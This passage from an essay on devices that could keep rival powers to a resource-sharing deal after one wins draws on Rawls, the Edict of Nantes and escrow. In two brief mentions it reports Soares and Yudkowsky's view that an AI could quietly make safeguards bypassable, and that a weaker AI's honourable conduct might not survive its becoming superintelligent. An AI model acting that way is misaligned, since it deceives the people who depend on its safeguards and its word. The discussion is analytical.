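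*A jointly built enforcer* would be an AI-run military force strong enough to punish either side. Whoever captured such a force could rule everyone, which is one reason nobody has built a world police force. Forethought hopes that two sides could jointly design AI systems whose motives are easy to check and hard to tamper with. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that two superintelligences could supervise the construction of a third and give it power in small steps, until it could carry out the deal itself. They don't think people could safely do this with a superintelligence, because an AI clever enough to help build robust safeguards could also make them easy to bypass. If the enforcer becomes stronger than both sides, it is effectively the winner, so its own values must include keeping the agreement.

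*Merging functions* makes each side depend on the other. The early members of what became the European Union gradually combined their trade policies, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2025 that major powers jointly develop frontier AI, which would merge the function most likely to produce a winner. Merging stops working if A can replace what B contributes, because A would then need B no more than any other winner would.

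Ord proposes *escrow* for moral trades. Each side deposits money with a third party and forfeits it if they break the deal. A large enough deposit can deter people from cheating even when they would probably get away with it. Contract law works similarly. Courts can make it expensive for an actor to back out of a film, though they don't force the actor to make it.

Forethought notes that nobody can deposit wealth they don't have yet. In the running example, each side has only 10 units to deposit but could gain 5,000 by reneging. An escrow that pays the loser does more good. Suppose each side puts 5 of its 10 units beyond the winner's reach, and the loser collects the combined 10. If the deposits don't otherwise affect the contest, the loser ends up with a value of about 1 instead of 0, which raises the value of the gamble from 2.0 to 2.5 for each side. This works without anyone keeping a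 promise, as long as the custodian survives the victory. The two sides could also add to the deposits as their wealth grows.

Each device tends to weaken before the agreement itself breaks down, so the parties have some chance to respond.

| Device | Early sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Balanced growth | One side restricts inspections or builds defences against retaliation |
| Staged renegotiation | One side arms as the deadline approaches and refuses to start talks early |
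| Self-commitment | One side updates its system without an inspection, or keeps a means of overriding it |
| Joint enforcer | One side supplies most of the parts or staff, or delays an instalment of power |
| Merged functions | One side builds its own duplicate of something they share |
| Escrow | The deposit shrinks relative to the gain from reneging, or comes within one side's reach |

A French example shows how long the warning can be. *Establishing Toleration* (Dees 1999) describes the Edict of Nantes, with which Henri IV ended France's religious wars in 1598. The edict gave the Protestant minority, the Huguenots, freedom to worship in most places where they were already established, and let them keep armed garrisons in key towns at the Crown's expense. They lost the garrisons after rebelling in the 1620s, though the peace treaties confirmed their religious rights. Louis XIV outlawed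 Protestantism in 1685, more than half a century after the Huguenots had lost the means to resist the Crown.

The garrisons made the Huguenots feel safer, but they were also part of the problem, because Catholics saw them as the army of a state within the state. An enforcement device that only one side controls can look like preparation to break the agreement, which is a good reason to prefer devices that both sides can inspect.

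### Terms that survive a shift in power

The edict's deeper weakness was that neither side valued toleration for its own sake. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) uses sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants to explain the difference between a truce and a consensus. Both faiths held that rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. They could accept toleration while neither could win, but either would have abandoned it once it became dominant.

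Rawls calls this kind of arrangement a *modus vivendi* and compares it to a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. If they draft the treaty well, everyone can see that neither state would gain by violating it. But each remains ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change.

In an overlapping consensus, people with different views accept the same terms, each for moral reasons found in their own view. A believer might support toleration because true faith must be free, while a follower of Kant supports it because people should govern their own lives. Rawls tests for such a consensus by asking whether a group would still support the terms if it became dominant. He was writing about the basic institutions of a democracy, but his test also suits a division, because the agreement matters only once somebody is dominant.

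Spohn's *From Consensus to Modus Vivendi?* discusses Charles Taylor and John Gray, two critics of Rawls who favour different forms of modus vivendi. Taylor still accepts a kind of overlapping consensus but denies that it has any neutral justification beyond the consensus itself. Such a consensus is enough for A and B, who don't need to share a justification as long as each has one that will survive its own victory. A truce that depends on a balance of power would not be enough, because total victory destroys the balance.

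It is less clear whether a consequentialist system can join such a consensus. Rawls doubted that utilitarians could, because suppressing some people's liberties might maximize welfare, but he hoped they might support just institutions indirectly, as a means to the greatest welfare. He later allowed that even classical utilitarianism could join. Samuel Scheffler disagreed, pointing out that in Rawls's own argument for his principles, people choosing principles for their society decisively reject utilitarianism. Chung (2008), in *Can Classical Utilitarianism Participate in Overlapping Consensus?*, replies that Scheffler has misunderstood the purpose of that argument.

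B mainly needs to know how A, as a utilitarian, would act when A is strongest. If A judges each act separately and can do more good with B's share, it would fail Rawls's test. It can pass if it judges acts by the best general rules and doesn't reconsider that approach after winning.

Followers of a totalizing view can also have reason to keep the division after they win, but only if their own doctrine supplies it. Their god might require people to keep oaths, even to unbelievers, or might value only freely offered worship. The view can still claim authority over everything, and its followers can still hope to convert everyone if they accept persuasion as the only permissible means. Followers of a view that requires them to win by any means can't honestly accept the terms as more than a truce.

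Rawls thought that a truce could gradually become a consensus. Most people haven't worked out how all their beliefs fit together, so they can come to value a peaceful arrangement before they ask whether their religion allows it. If they later find a conflict, they may revise their doctrine and keep the arrangement. People also find it hard to believe that neighbours they have long trusted are damned.

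Dees is less optimistic. He argues that in France the two sides preferred their uneasy truce to accepting toleration as good, because accepting it would have meant giving up the duty to make their own faith supreme. If both had wanted deeper toleration and merely distrusted each other, better institutions could have solved the problem. Since they didn't want it, their values had to change first, and Dees thinks argument alone couldn't have changed them.

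He contrasts France with England, where the Toleration Act of 1689 lasted and its protections slowly widened. The English had supportive monarchs, many small sects that all needed toleration, and a common enemy in Louis XIV. We can't tell from two countries which of these mattered most. But the comparison suggests that A and B should have some work to do together, because people learn to trust each other more through shared projects than by agreeing to leave each other alone.

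The main obstacle to relying on this process is that it is slow. Rawls expected it to take generations, and England didn't fully emancipate Catholics until 1829. If A and B are a few years from a decisive victory, they should look for reasons that each view already contains. Each could publish its own explanation of why it must make the transfer after winning, have its recognized authorities approve the explanation, and teach it to the people who will control the transfer.

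Rawls's account also suggests how to draft the terms. He thought political principles should be simple enough for people to see when others are following them. Citizens with conflicting interests will distrust elaborate calculations of welfare, even sincere ones. "Transfer these 5,000 units by this date" is therefore safer than "transfer whatever would be fair". A and B also need to agree in advance on what counts as evidence that someone has won or broken the terms.

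### Judging a partner before signing

How much B needs to know about A depends on what B gives up by signing. In the running example, if B gives up nothing, a promise of an even split can only help it. But if B has to disarm enough that its chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%, then B, which would keep its own word, should sign only if A is at least 23% likely to share. If B has to give up all chance of winning, the minimum is 54%. If the promised share is only 1,087 units, it is 66%.

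A's willingness to settle the matter for good is evidence of whether it will keep the agreement. Rawls says that people who refuse to take basic rights off the political agenda show that they are ready to reopen old conflicts when circumstances favour them. If A wants to recalculate the share after the contest, B should assume that A will do so in its own favour.

B can also offer A one of the commitment devices and see how it responds. A logarithmic A that intends to keep an even split gives up nothing by accepting a reliable device. If it intends to renege, it loses a 50% chance of gaining 0.30. A linear A that intends to renege loses a 50% chance of gaining 5,000 units, so B learns more from a linear partner's refusal. An honest A might refuse a device because it could misfire, so B should ask whether A would accept a safer one.

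Doctrines that A adopted before it needed B are better evidence of what it believes than ones it produces during the negotiations. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, when the federal government was pressing the Church to end it. A rival under similar pressure might claim that its god had always favoured sharing. But most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, so people can come to sincerely believe a doctrine that was adopted under pressure. B should check whether A's members teach the new doctrine to their children and accept it even when it works against their interests.

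B should also ask whose word it is trusting. According to Dees, French Catholics and Protestants trusted each other less than they trusted Henri IV, who had led the Protestants before converting to Catholicism. An assassin killed him in 1610, and Protestant confidence soon collapsed. If only A's present leader supports the agreement, B needs to know who will succeed that leader.

A delay in signing can look like bad faith when A only wants better terms. In Forethought's model, if the two sides will divide the surplus equally whenever they sign, the stronger side gains by waiting. B can respond by offering A a larger share for signing now. Treating every delay as a threat would be dangerous. Dees describes how the Huguenots came to believe that Catholics would attack them whatever they did, so striking first seemed their best option. Their rebellion then confirmed what many Catholics already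 believed about them.

None of these signs helps much if A is a young AI that will later become superintelligent. Soares and Yudkowsky expect that a weaker AI might talk and even act like an honourable person because people trained it to, but that this wouldn't last once it became far more capable.

### Letting a party out of a bad bargain

A party may hesitate to sign a permanent agreement because it doesn't yet understand what it would be giving away. Forethought recounts that in the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people had little experience of such investments and were struggling with hyperinflation, and they sold their vouchers for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A clause for undoing mistakes this large would make an agreement fairer and might persuade cautious parties to sign.

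Courts release people from some contracts because of duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, but usually not for poor judgment alone. Forethought suggests also letting a judge void agreements about the far future if seriously bad reasoning led to their signing. The parties might name a future AI model as the judge.

A winner that regrets the agreement can always claim that it was mistaken when it signed. The parties can make this harder by recording their evidence, estimated odds and reasons at signing, and barring the judge from considering anything later. If possible, the judge shouldn't know which side won. The parties could also require each side to raise any claim while the outcome is still uncertain, say before either has a 75% chance of winning. After that, a winner could void the agreement only by proving that the other side had deceived it. The general grounds for release from a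 promise, such as duress, would have to fit within the same limits. The judge also needs protection from the winner, so these clauses rely on the same devices as the rest of the agreement.

The terms that apply after a judge voids the agreed split matter just as much. If the winner then keeps everything, it has a strong reason to bring a claim. The agreement could instead fall back to a smaller share, such as the 11% that a winner with a weak reason would still hand over. Suppose the judge wrongly voids an even split one time in ten. Cancelling the share would lower the agreement's value to each side by 0.17, while falling back to 11% would lower it by only 0.02. If the judge finds that the original odds were false, the fallback should be the share the parties would have agreed on if they had known the true odds.

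Another protection is to limit how much anyone can promise. Forethought suggests society might stop individuals from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. If A and B adopted the same limit, their agreement would still be worth 3.48 to each, and a winner who had made a terrible bargain would keep 9,000 units.
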